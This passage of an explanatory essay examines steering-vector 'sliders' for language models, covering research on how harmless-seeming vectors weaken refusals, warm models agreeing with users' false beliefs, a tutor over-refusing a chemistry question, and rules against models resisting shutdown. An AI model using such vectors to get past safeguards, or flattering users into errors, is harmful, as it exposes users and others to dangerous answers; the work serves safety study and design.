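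The overall comparison gives eleven kinds of damage equal weight, but some may not matter for a particular use. An airline, for example, may not care if its assistant gets worse at algebra. The comparison also measures how well each method produces a concept, not how well it lets users adjust the concept's strength, which is the purpose of a slider. Yang and colleagues still consider steering useful because prompting has no explicit way to adjust strength continuously.

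### How a harmless-looking vector can weaken refusals

Overlap is most worrying when it involves refusals. Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

Take the steering vector from the first worked example, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose it belongs to a slider marked "Brief". Suppose also that *r* = (1, 0) is a refusal-related direction, along which the model becomes *less* likely to refuse. To find the overlap, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

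overlap = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

At full strength, the slider therefore moves the activation 0.6 along a direction that has nothing to do with brevity. Subtracting that part gives

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The new vector has length 0.8, while the old one had length 1. Dividing the new vector by 0.8 restores the original length and gives (0, 1).

In the earlier example, the original vector changed the passenger's activation from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8). The corrected vector changes it to (2, 2), which leaves the first number, the one connected with refusals, unchanged. If brevity depends only on the second number, the corrected slider also makes answers slightly briefer than the original slider did. If brevity depends partly on the first number too, the correction removes some of the intended effect.

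A vector can also overlap in the opposite direction, so that the model becomes more cautious as the user turns the slider up and less cautious as she turns it down. A developer therefore has to test both ends of the slider.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in six open models. Harmful requests were generally more likely to succeed with vectors that pointed away from refusal, and less likely with vectors that pointed towards it. In one set of tests, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

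The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made the models more resistant to harmful requests, though it might sound risky. Developers therefore can't assume a slider is safe because its name sounds harmless. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Steering Externalities* that vectors built entirely from harmless data weakened the safeguards of three older open models, and they call for rigorous audits.

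### Correcting a vector

Li and Kasneci found that subtracting the known refusal direction from a steering vector only modestly helps preserve refusals. Refusals depend on several directions, and a steering vector doesn't always weaken them through the standard one.

In August 2026 they published a method that searches for the direction to remove. The software starts with a random direction, subtracts it from the steering vector and compares the steered model with the unsteered one. It then repeatedly adjusts the direction to restore refusals of harmful requests. During the search, the vector must keep nearly all its intended effect, and the model must not become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

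They tested the result on three open models. The figures are the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Known refusal direction removed | Li and Kasneci's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. They mostly kept their intended effect, which was often slightly stronger than before, but in one model it fell to about three-quarters of its original size when the team steered towards the traits. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions rose by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with the unsteered model.

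Most of the tests used requests worded to get around the model's safeguards. With plainly worded requests, uncorrected steering raised the success rate by only 0.6 points on the smaller Qwen model, 1.4 on the larger one and 8.0 on Llama. A user who turns up a slider is therefore unlikely to get dangerous instructions by accident, and the greater risk is that the slider helps someone who is already trying to get them.

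All three models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in the strongest chatbots is unknown. It may not disappear, because in the Qwen models that Li and colleagues compared, a given amount of overlap affected safety more as the models grew from 7 to 32 billion weights.

The main experiment also steered traits that few people would want sliders for, namely corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. But Li and Kasneci tried some other vectors on the smaller Qwen model. One for conciseness raised the average success rate of harmful requests by 8.0 points, and one for sycophancy raised it by 10.6. The correction brought both below the unsteered rate. These results come from only one model, but they suggest that even a slider with a label as harmless as "Brief" could make a model less safe.

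The correction fixes steering's effect on refusals but does little else. Without steering, Llama answered 81.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Steering towards corrigibility lowered its accuracy by 6.8 percentage points with the original vector and 6.7 with the corrected one. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy didn't fall with the original vector and fell by one point with the corrected one, so a developer can't assume that a slider will affect accuracy equally in different models.

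### Warmth and accuracy

A control can also harm the user who chose it. Warmth is the clearest example, because people may want it most when they are upset and least likely to check the model's answers.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that training five models to sound warmer made them give wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The researchers trained the models on replies from 1,617 real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

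The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

This research concerns training, not steering, so its figures can't be used to estimate what a "Warmth" slider would do. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested written instructions to be warm and found a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy. Prompting evidently has side effects too, so the airline couldn't avoid the problem just by having its slider change the model's written instructions.

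In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) doubt that warmth was the main cause. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale and added a neutral version that kept the original replies. Training on the neutral version did about as much harm as training on the warm one, and sometimes more. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They blame the mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

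Ibrahim and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training three of their models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The two results may be compatible, because training on these conversations could do some harm regardless of style, and a blunt style could offset that harm.

Shi and colleagues' own data also suggest that training models to be warm in every reply can make them less honest. In another experiment, they trained models on examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version, the replies were always warm. In the other, the tone matched the task, with firm answers to users who wanted agreement and warm ones to people who needed support. Constant warmth lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.31 to 0.22 and 0.68 to 0.55. When the tone matched the task,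 the models scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62.

An ordinary steering slider resembles the constant version, because the software adds the same vector whether users are grieving or asking about the dose of a medicine. If steering has a similar effect, a better control might let users ask for warmth when they talk about their feelings and plain answers when they ask about facts. Users could easily describe that condition in a sentence but couldn't set it with a single number.

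### What screening can cover

Evidence about the effects of steering strengthens the case for keeping these sliders from users, which had rested mainly on users' lack of skill. Steering can make answers less relevant and less accurate and can weaken refusals, and a prompt often has more effect with fewer drawbacks. A user who sees only her own answers is unlikely to notice most of this.

The best reply is that developers can screen vectors before anyone uses them. Li and Kasneci's results support this for a short list of fixed sliders. A developer could make the vectors, correct them, measure what remains and drop any that do too much harm. The testing is manageable. On the smaller Qwen model, the conciseness vector raised the success of plainly worded harmful requests from 2.4% to 4.6%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for satisfaction ratings, detecting a rise of that size reliably takes

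16 × 0.035 × 0.965 ÷ 0.022² ≈ 1,100

requests with the slider on and as many with it off, where 0.035 is the average of the two rates. Software can send and score that many without much trouble, though the developer would have to repeat the test for each slider and for each position that matters.

However, screening detects only the problems that the tests measure. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would have approved them. The warm models made errors most often when the researchers added feelings and mistaken beliefs to the questions, as real users do. Developers can easily add such questions to their tests now, but they will have to find other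 gaps before they can close them.

Custom sliders are much harder to screen. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes, but Li and Kasneci's correction takes about 90 minutes on one powerful graphics processor for a model of 7 or 8 billion weights. DimSteer creates up to three new sliders for every prompt. Correcting three at that rate would take about four and a half hours, while the writer waits only about 15 seconds for a draft.

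Reusing a correction would save time, but in one test it removed only part of the harm. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for their three main traits and removed the result from the sycophancy vector, which they had not used in the average. This reduced the rise in successful harmful requests from 10.6 points to 4.7. A correction made specifically for the sycophancy vector lowered the rate to 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model.

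The software could also measure each new vector's overlap with the known refusal direction, which takes almost no time, and block vectors that overlap too much. This would catch some bad vectors, but overlap predicted almost nothing in the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested. That model had 3 billion weights, close to the 4 billion in the model DimSteer runs on. Overlap also doesn't measure a vector's effect on accuracy. For now, a user who wants an untested slider would be safer with one that changes a hidden instruction, though the warmth research suggests that this can have side effects too.

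Using several sliders at once creates a different problem, because small overlaps add up. Suppose three vectors each have an overlap of 0.2 with a direction that weakens refusals. Each may pass when tested alone, but with all three at full strength, the overlaps total 0.6, the same as in the worked example. The software could cap this sum, just as it could cap the total push.

Correcting each vector separately doesn't fully solve this. Li and Kasneci found a somewhat different harmful direction for each trait, so a vector with its own harmful direction removed may still overlap with another trait's. They steered one trait at a time, so they didn't test how corrected vectors behave together.

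Steering vectors can also interfere with each other's intended effects. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone point in partly opposite directions, with an overlap of −0.45 when both have length 1. If a user turns both sliders fully up, she gets only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 times the labelled push towards each. The vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone overlap by 0.46, so turning both fully up gives her 1.46 times the labelled push towards each. A cap on the total push would limit the excess in the second case but would not correct the shortfall in the first.

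*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits on one model at maximum steering strength. The traits combined well in 64 pairs, one trait dominated the other in 67, and the traits interfered destructively in 40. In all 40 destructive pairs, the model didn't show much of either trait naturally, but steering could easily bring out each one. Such traits are the most tempting to put on sliders, yet a third of the pairs made up entirely of them interfered destructively. Gentler settings might reduce the interference.

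Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining up to four writing styles, and with every method the styles became significantly weaker as more were added. However, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors works reliably if each one acts at the right layer and strength, though it tested only three attributes, including language and conciseness. This result supports offering a few sliders that a developer has tuned together much more than it supports letting users combine whatever they like.

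*Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* explains why tuning sliders separately may not be enough. Researchers usually make each slider's vector from the activations of an unsteered model. A slider that acts at an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers, where the next slider's vector may no longer point towards its trait. A passenger who turns up "Warmth" could therefore change what her "Detail" slider does, even if both sliders had passed their tests.

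## How developers, operators and users could divide access

If a "Warmth" slider can change what a "Detail" slider does, someone has to be responsible for their combined effect. Companies that sell access to language models already have rules about who may change a model's behaviour and who can overrule whom, but they wrote them for text instructions.

### The rules for written instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI calls a customer who builds a product on its models a "developer", so an operator such as the airline would use the developer level.

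| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, sometimes in a hidden message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI; the operator can replace the default |
| User | The end user, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI or the operator; the user can replace the default |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Anyone, even without saying so |

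The airline's ban on discussing the weather would be a developer-level instruction, so it should override a passenger's request for a forecast. If she asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, her request implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. In March 2026, OpenAI said that a hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but that the assistant should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-level rule against abuse.

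OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. It gives operators broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". But competition may not stop an airline from restricting users too much, since few people choose a flight for its chatbot.

In October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one organised around five values, such as honesty and faithfulness to human intent, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally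 unchanged. However, the duty to control the unintended effects of a model's actions moved from the root level, where nobody could waive it, to the user level, where a user can. The change may make little practical difference, but it shows that a company can give users a control by editing a document.

Anthropic's constitution has a similar order for Claude's "principals", which are Anthropic, operators and end users. Operators can widen or narrow what users may adjust, but they can't give users more permissions than they have themselves. Users can ask Claude to swear or give harsh feedback unless an operator disallows it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be warier of requests that unlock behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

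An operator may limit the help Claude gives users, but may not direct it to act against their interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services if a life is at risk.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026. The code is meant to guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Operators take responsibility for using the models appropriately. The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Under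 the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than seriously break the code to complete it.

All three arrangements depend on the model reading instructions and working out which one ranks higher. It doesn't always succeed, even with text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules.

A steering vector is harder to place in the hierarchy of instructions because it isn't an instruction. The model can recognise that a user who types "ignore your safety rules" lacks the authority. But when she drags a slider, the software changes the activations, and there is no request for the model to refuse. Li and Kasneci found that a vector for conciseness made harmful requests more likely to succeed, so a slider could let a user weaken a root-level rule that she couldn't override in words. Companies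 therefore can't extend their present rules to internals just by adding sliders at the user level, and software outside the model would have to enforce the limits.

### What current products offer

ChatGPT's menus for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis are a mass-market version of the style slider. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates them to December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of a new model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that they probably extend custom instructions, the text that users write to apply to every chat.

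OpenAI's help page describes the intended results but not the mechanism. Someone who chooses "Less" warmth should get replies of the same length and completeness in a more neutral tone. The description of "More" warmth doesn't include this assurance, although Ibrahim and colleagues found more errors with increased warmth. Neither description mentions accuracy. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level, which is a form of bounded control through text.

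Operators who rent a model get little more access. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an operator's message can include settings as well as text, but the only setting listed is a cap on reply length. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, began selling access to steering in December 2024, but the models it offered were Meta's open Llama models. An airline that wants to steer activations will therefore probably need a model whose weights it can download, or a host that runs one for it.

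### Open weights

Anyone who can run an open model has the same access to its internals as the company that trained it. Small models, like most of those in the steering studies, can run on a good home computer.

Keeping sliders out of the airline's app therefore does little to stop people who are determined to misuse a model. The restriction still helps if the airline's model can do dangerous things that no open model can, but it may help less whenever a better open model comes out.

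Open weights also move the decision from the developer to the operator. If the airline runs an open model on its own servers, it can put any slider in its app. The developer can recommend a safe range but can't enforce it, and can't recall the weights if somebody discovers a problem. The airline would have to do the screening itself or buy it. If another company hosts the model, the airline can't count on that company's rules to apply. Microsoft's draft code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, and Hennis points out that hosting another model doesn't bring it under the code.

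Open models also let outside researchers test a vector without asking permission, and most of the evidence about side effects came from such tests. With a closed model, researchers mostly have to rely on the developer's claims about how a slider affects accuracy. Open models are therefore the easiest to check as well as the easiest to misuse, and a developer that restricts access for safety should expect people to ask for its test results.

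### What European law requires

The European Union already requires some online platforms to let users choose how content is recommended. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act, which exempts small companies, requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most to their recommendations and why, and to list any options users have for changing those criteria. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear.

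Article 27 doesn't require platforms to create any options, but Article 38 does for the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option, such as a chronological feed, that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

Article 38 lets people turn profiling off but not correct a profile, so a viewer whose profile is wrong must either keep the mistake or give up personalisation altogether. But an off switch is easier to audit than a correction, because it is much easier to see whether a feed is in date order than whether a platform has really stopped treating someone as a fan of prison films. The act also makes the largest platforms pay for independent audits every year.

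The number of people who use such an option probably depends on how the platform presents it. Pre-selected settings influenced people's choices in Ofcom's experiment, and Article 38 allows a platform to pre-select the profiled feed, so use of the alternative may well be low.

No comparable duty covers language models in general. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to inform the companies that build on them. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but it gives users no right to settings. The Digital Services Act could apply to a chatbot that also serves as a large search engine, but only to its recommendation system.

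Data protection law comes closer. The EU's current regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive that Kay cited, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That right would cover a stored note that a passenger travels for business. It is much less clear whether the right covers an estimate of her income that exists only in the model's activations while the model writes a reply.

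### Four tests for dividing access

The law and company rules leave most of the question open, so for any proposed control it helps to ask who knows its effects, who bears the harm if it goes wrong, who can check that it works, and who can undo it. The answers for reading internals differ from those for changing them.

| Test | Reading | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the effects? | The user knows whether a label fits her; the developer knows how often such labels are wrong | The developer, from tests; the operator, for its own kind of question |
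| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the user, through discomfort, lost privacy or misplaced trust | The user, and sometimes people who never saw the setting |
| Who can check it? | The user can spot a wrong label, but not whether the model uses it | Whoever can run the same questions with and without the setting |
| Who can undo it? | Anyone can hide a display, but not take back what it revealed | The user can reset the control, but not its results |

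The tests often conflict, so some have to count for more. Harm to others should probably count most, because a user can accept a risk for herself but not for somebody else. The landlord with the "Frank" slider may know exactly what tone he wants and be able to reset it at once, but neither helps the tenant who has lost her flat.

When the harm falls on the user, it matters most that she knows about it. The developer could print its test results beside the slider, for example "makes about 2 more answers in 100 wrong at full strength", and she could decide whether a friendlier tone is worth the extra errors. But the developer has an interest in good results, which is a reason for outside auditors to repeat the tests, as they do when they check the largest platforms.

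Supporters of user control tend to give too much weight to users' ability to undo a setting, which will matter even less as chatbots take actions. If an assistant set to "Decisive" has bought a non-refundable ticket, moving the slider back won't return the money. An operator might therefore reasonably allow a wider range of settings for conversation than for purchases.

On all four tests, the case for letting users read a model's internals is stronger than the case for letting users change them. A wrong reading can upset or mislead someone, but it doesn't change the model's answers. The main exception concerns refusals, as the example of a tutoring service shows.

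### A tutoring service

Suppose a company sells schools an online tutor for pupils aged 13 to 17. It rents a language model and, unlike most operators now, can access the model's activations. The company is the operator and a 14-year-old pupil is the end user, although her school chose the service and pays for it. The three views would probably divide four possible controls like this.

| Control | User control | Developer control | Bounded control |
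|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of education level | The pupil sees it and sets it | The pupil states her level in words | The pupil sees it and chooses among tested levels |
| Warmth | The pupil sets it, with a warning about errors | The pupil asks for it in words | The pupil sets it within a tested range |
| Custom steering vector | The pupil or her teacher makes one | Only the developer makes vectors | The operator proposes one and the developer screens it |
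| Refusal of dangerous requests | The pupil gets an explanation but no slider | The developer decides | The developer sets a minimum and the operator can add to it |

#### The estimate of her education

The pupil has recently moved from abroad and writes in short, simple sentences. The model wrongly infers that she is a much younger child and leaves the hard parts out of its explanations. She doesn't know that anything is missing, so she may think the subject is easy until she takes the exam.

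A display would help her because she knows what school year she is in, would easily spot a wrong label, and is the one harmed by the mistake. OpenAI's new rules warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as Mowshowitz quotes them. They also encourage the model to work what it knows about a user into its answers silently or naturally when it can. This makes conversation smoother, but it gives the pupil no sign that a wrong guess is shaping her lessons.

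The wording matters because she is a child. She can correct "Explaining at the level of an 11-year-old", but "education: low" might just discourage her.

The case for letting her change the estimate is weaker than the case for showing it to her. She knows her school year, but not necessarily how well she understands fractions, which is partly what the tutor is meant to assess. She might also choose a low level to get easier exercises. A wrong choice would mostly harm her, so the service could let her try other levels, as Kay suggested, but record her choice separately from the tutor's assessment so that her teacher could see both.

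A stored line reading "is in the ninth year of school" would make much of the correction, so activation steering may not be the best method. The service could use the display to check whether the estimate had changed. If it hadn't, steering would be useful, but the developer would need to test whether raising the level changed anything besides the difficulty.

Age needs separate treatment. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the Model Spec allows OpenAI to vary its system-level rules by age. If those protections depended on the model's estimate of age, a pupil who could edit that estimate could remove them by setting it to an adult age. She might also remove them by accident when raising her education level to "university", if the model's directions for age and education overlap. The service should use the school's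 records of her age for safety decisions, and let her correct the model's estimate only where it affects explanations.

Conversely, a model may mistake an adult for a child because of the way she writes. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect evidence. An adult mistaken for a child would benefit from seeing the model's estimate of her age, but she would need some proof of age to change which rules apply to her.

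#### Warmth

Warmth is a matter of taste for most of a lesson. But pupils state false beliefs all the time, often when they are frustrated, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made the most additional errors in those conditions. If a pupil writes that she feels stupid and that she thinks minus 3 times minus 7 is minus 21, the tutor has to respond kindly and still correct the sign.

The student can judge the tutor's tone, but she needs a tutor because she can't reliably judge the mathematics. She can easily reset the slider, but she may carry a mistake it taught her into her next test. This control therefore does badly on knowledge and checking, even though the student who wants it is also the one who would suffer. A warning would be enough for many adults, but a 14-year-old may have little idea what "more errors" would mean for her exam.

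Bounded control works fairly well here. The developer would test the slider on both ordinary questions and wrong answers from upset pupils, and the service would switch it off whenever the tutor marks work. If even a small adjustment made the tutor's explanations less accurate, the service could use a written instruction instead.

The service and the pupil may also want different things, for example if the school likes an encouraging tutor and the pupil wants a blunt one. Under the current rules for text, the operator's instruction would take precedence, but there is little reason to overrule her on something that affects only her. OpenAI argues that overly strict operators will lose customers to competitors, but that doesn't help her, because her school chose the tutor and she can't switch.

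A more serious conflict arises if the company turns the warmth up for everyone because pupils then spend longer on the service. Anthropic's rule that operators may not turn Claude against users applies to instructions that Claude can read and decline, but Claude can't decline a vector. A developer who gives operators access to activations would therefore have to restrict which vectors they can use, or at least make them tell users which ones are on. This is one reason to be as careful about operators' access as about users'. Another is that an operator's bad setting can spoil lessons for every pupil, not just for the one who chose it.

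#### A vector made to order

A teacher might want a tutor that asks more questions and gives fewer answers. With a few dozen examples of each style, software could make a suitable vector in minutes. A pupil could use examples of finished homework and of hints to make a vector that pushes the tutor towards doing her work for her. The company may have instructed the tutor never to do that, but her vector would change the model's activations directly instead of adding text that conflicts with the instruction.

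A new vector does badly on all four tests. Nobody knows its effects yet, including the person who made it. If a teacher applies it to the model her class uses, thirty pupils bear any harm. Few teachers have time to check it with thousands of test questions, and one who notices a problem in June can't undo a year of its effects on her pupils.

The rest of the division depends largely on how long screening takes. If 200 teachers each made one vector, correcting them all by Li and Kasneci's method would take 300 hours at 90 minutes per vector, not counting tests of accuracy. The same company could screen one vector for all 200 teachers in an afternoon or two. It therefore makes sense for the operator to collect requests, propose the most popular ones to the developer and add those that pass to a shared list. Teachers with unusual requests could still write them as instructions, which have a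 known priority.

Supporters of user control would object that this makes teachers ask for permission, and that interesting ideas are often unpopular. A practice area might partly address the objection. A teacher could try an unscreened vector there on her own questions, without affecting anyone else, and learn enough to decide whether to request it. The developer would still have to keep the model's other safeguards in place, such as a filter that checks each answer after the model writes it, because someone else could easily use a teacher's login.

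#### Refusals

The pupil asks why some metals explode in water, and the tutor refuses because it mistakes the question for a request to make a bomb. She has good reason to be annoyed, but even a committed supporter of user control has little argument for giving her a slider for refusals. It would be dangerous in a way that the other sliders are not, because a dangerous answer might harm strangers who had no say in the setting. Her right to information about herself doesn't support giving her the slider either, since the threshold for refusing isn't a fact about her.

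Read access is also riskier here than elsewhere. If the screen showed a live "danger" score for each question, someone with bad intentions could reword a request until the score fell and only then send it. The pupil can get most of the benefit without seeing the score. The tutor could explain in a sentence how it interpreted her question and offer a button that sends the refusal to a teacher for review. The developer could use reports like hers to reduce needless refusals of chemistry questions.

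The operator has a reasonable claim to make the tutor more cautious than the developer requires, because the tutor serves children, but that power also needs a limit. If a pupil writes that she has swallowed something poisonous, she could die if the tutor refuses to discuss poisons. Anthropic's written protections for users already require Claude to point them to emergency help, whatever the operator says. If the operator could use a vector to make the tutor refuse more often, the developer would have to test that the tutor still pointed pupils to emergency help at the highest setting.

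### When a setting causes harm

Suppose the pupil has set warmth to its maximum and tells the tutor that she is going to mix bleach and vinegar for an experiment at home, which she thinks is safe. The tutor warmly agrees that it is safe. The mixture gives off chlorine gas and she ends up in hospital.

The companies' rules for instructions don't settle who should pay. Microsoft says that operators assume responsibility for appropriate use, but Hennis notes that its hierarchy governs the model's behaviour and doesn't change legal or contractual duties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses such as the passenger's missed flight. It can apply to the makers of both a defective product and a defective component, so the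 tutoring company and the model's developer could each be liable.

Courts applying the directive will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. It is very foreseeable that a pupil will drag a slider to the end of its range, so neither company could easily argue that she misused it. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but it would be harsh to blame a 14-year-old for believing her tutor.

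A sensible division of the loss would depend on what each party could have prevented. If the slider caused the error within the range the developer had approved, the developer missed something in testing and should bear much of the loss. If the tutoring company had widened the range, or had never tried the slider on chemistry questions, more of the loss should fall on the company. An adult who read a clear warning about accuracy and turned the warmth up anyway might have to bear part of the loss from his own injuries, and he would owe something to a neighbour who breathed the gas.

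All of this requires good records. The service would need to log who moved each slider, the strength they set, and the version of the vector behind it, because an update may change the vector without changing the label. Lawyers could then put the pupil's question to the tutor many times with warmth at its maximum and many times at zero, and compare the answers.
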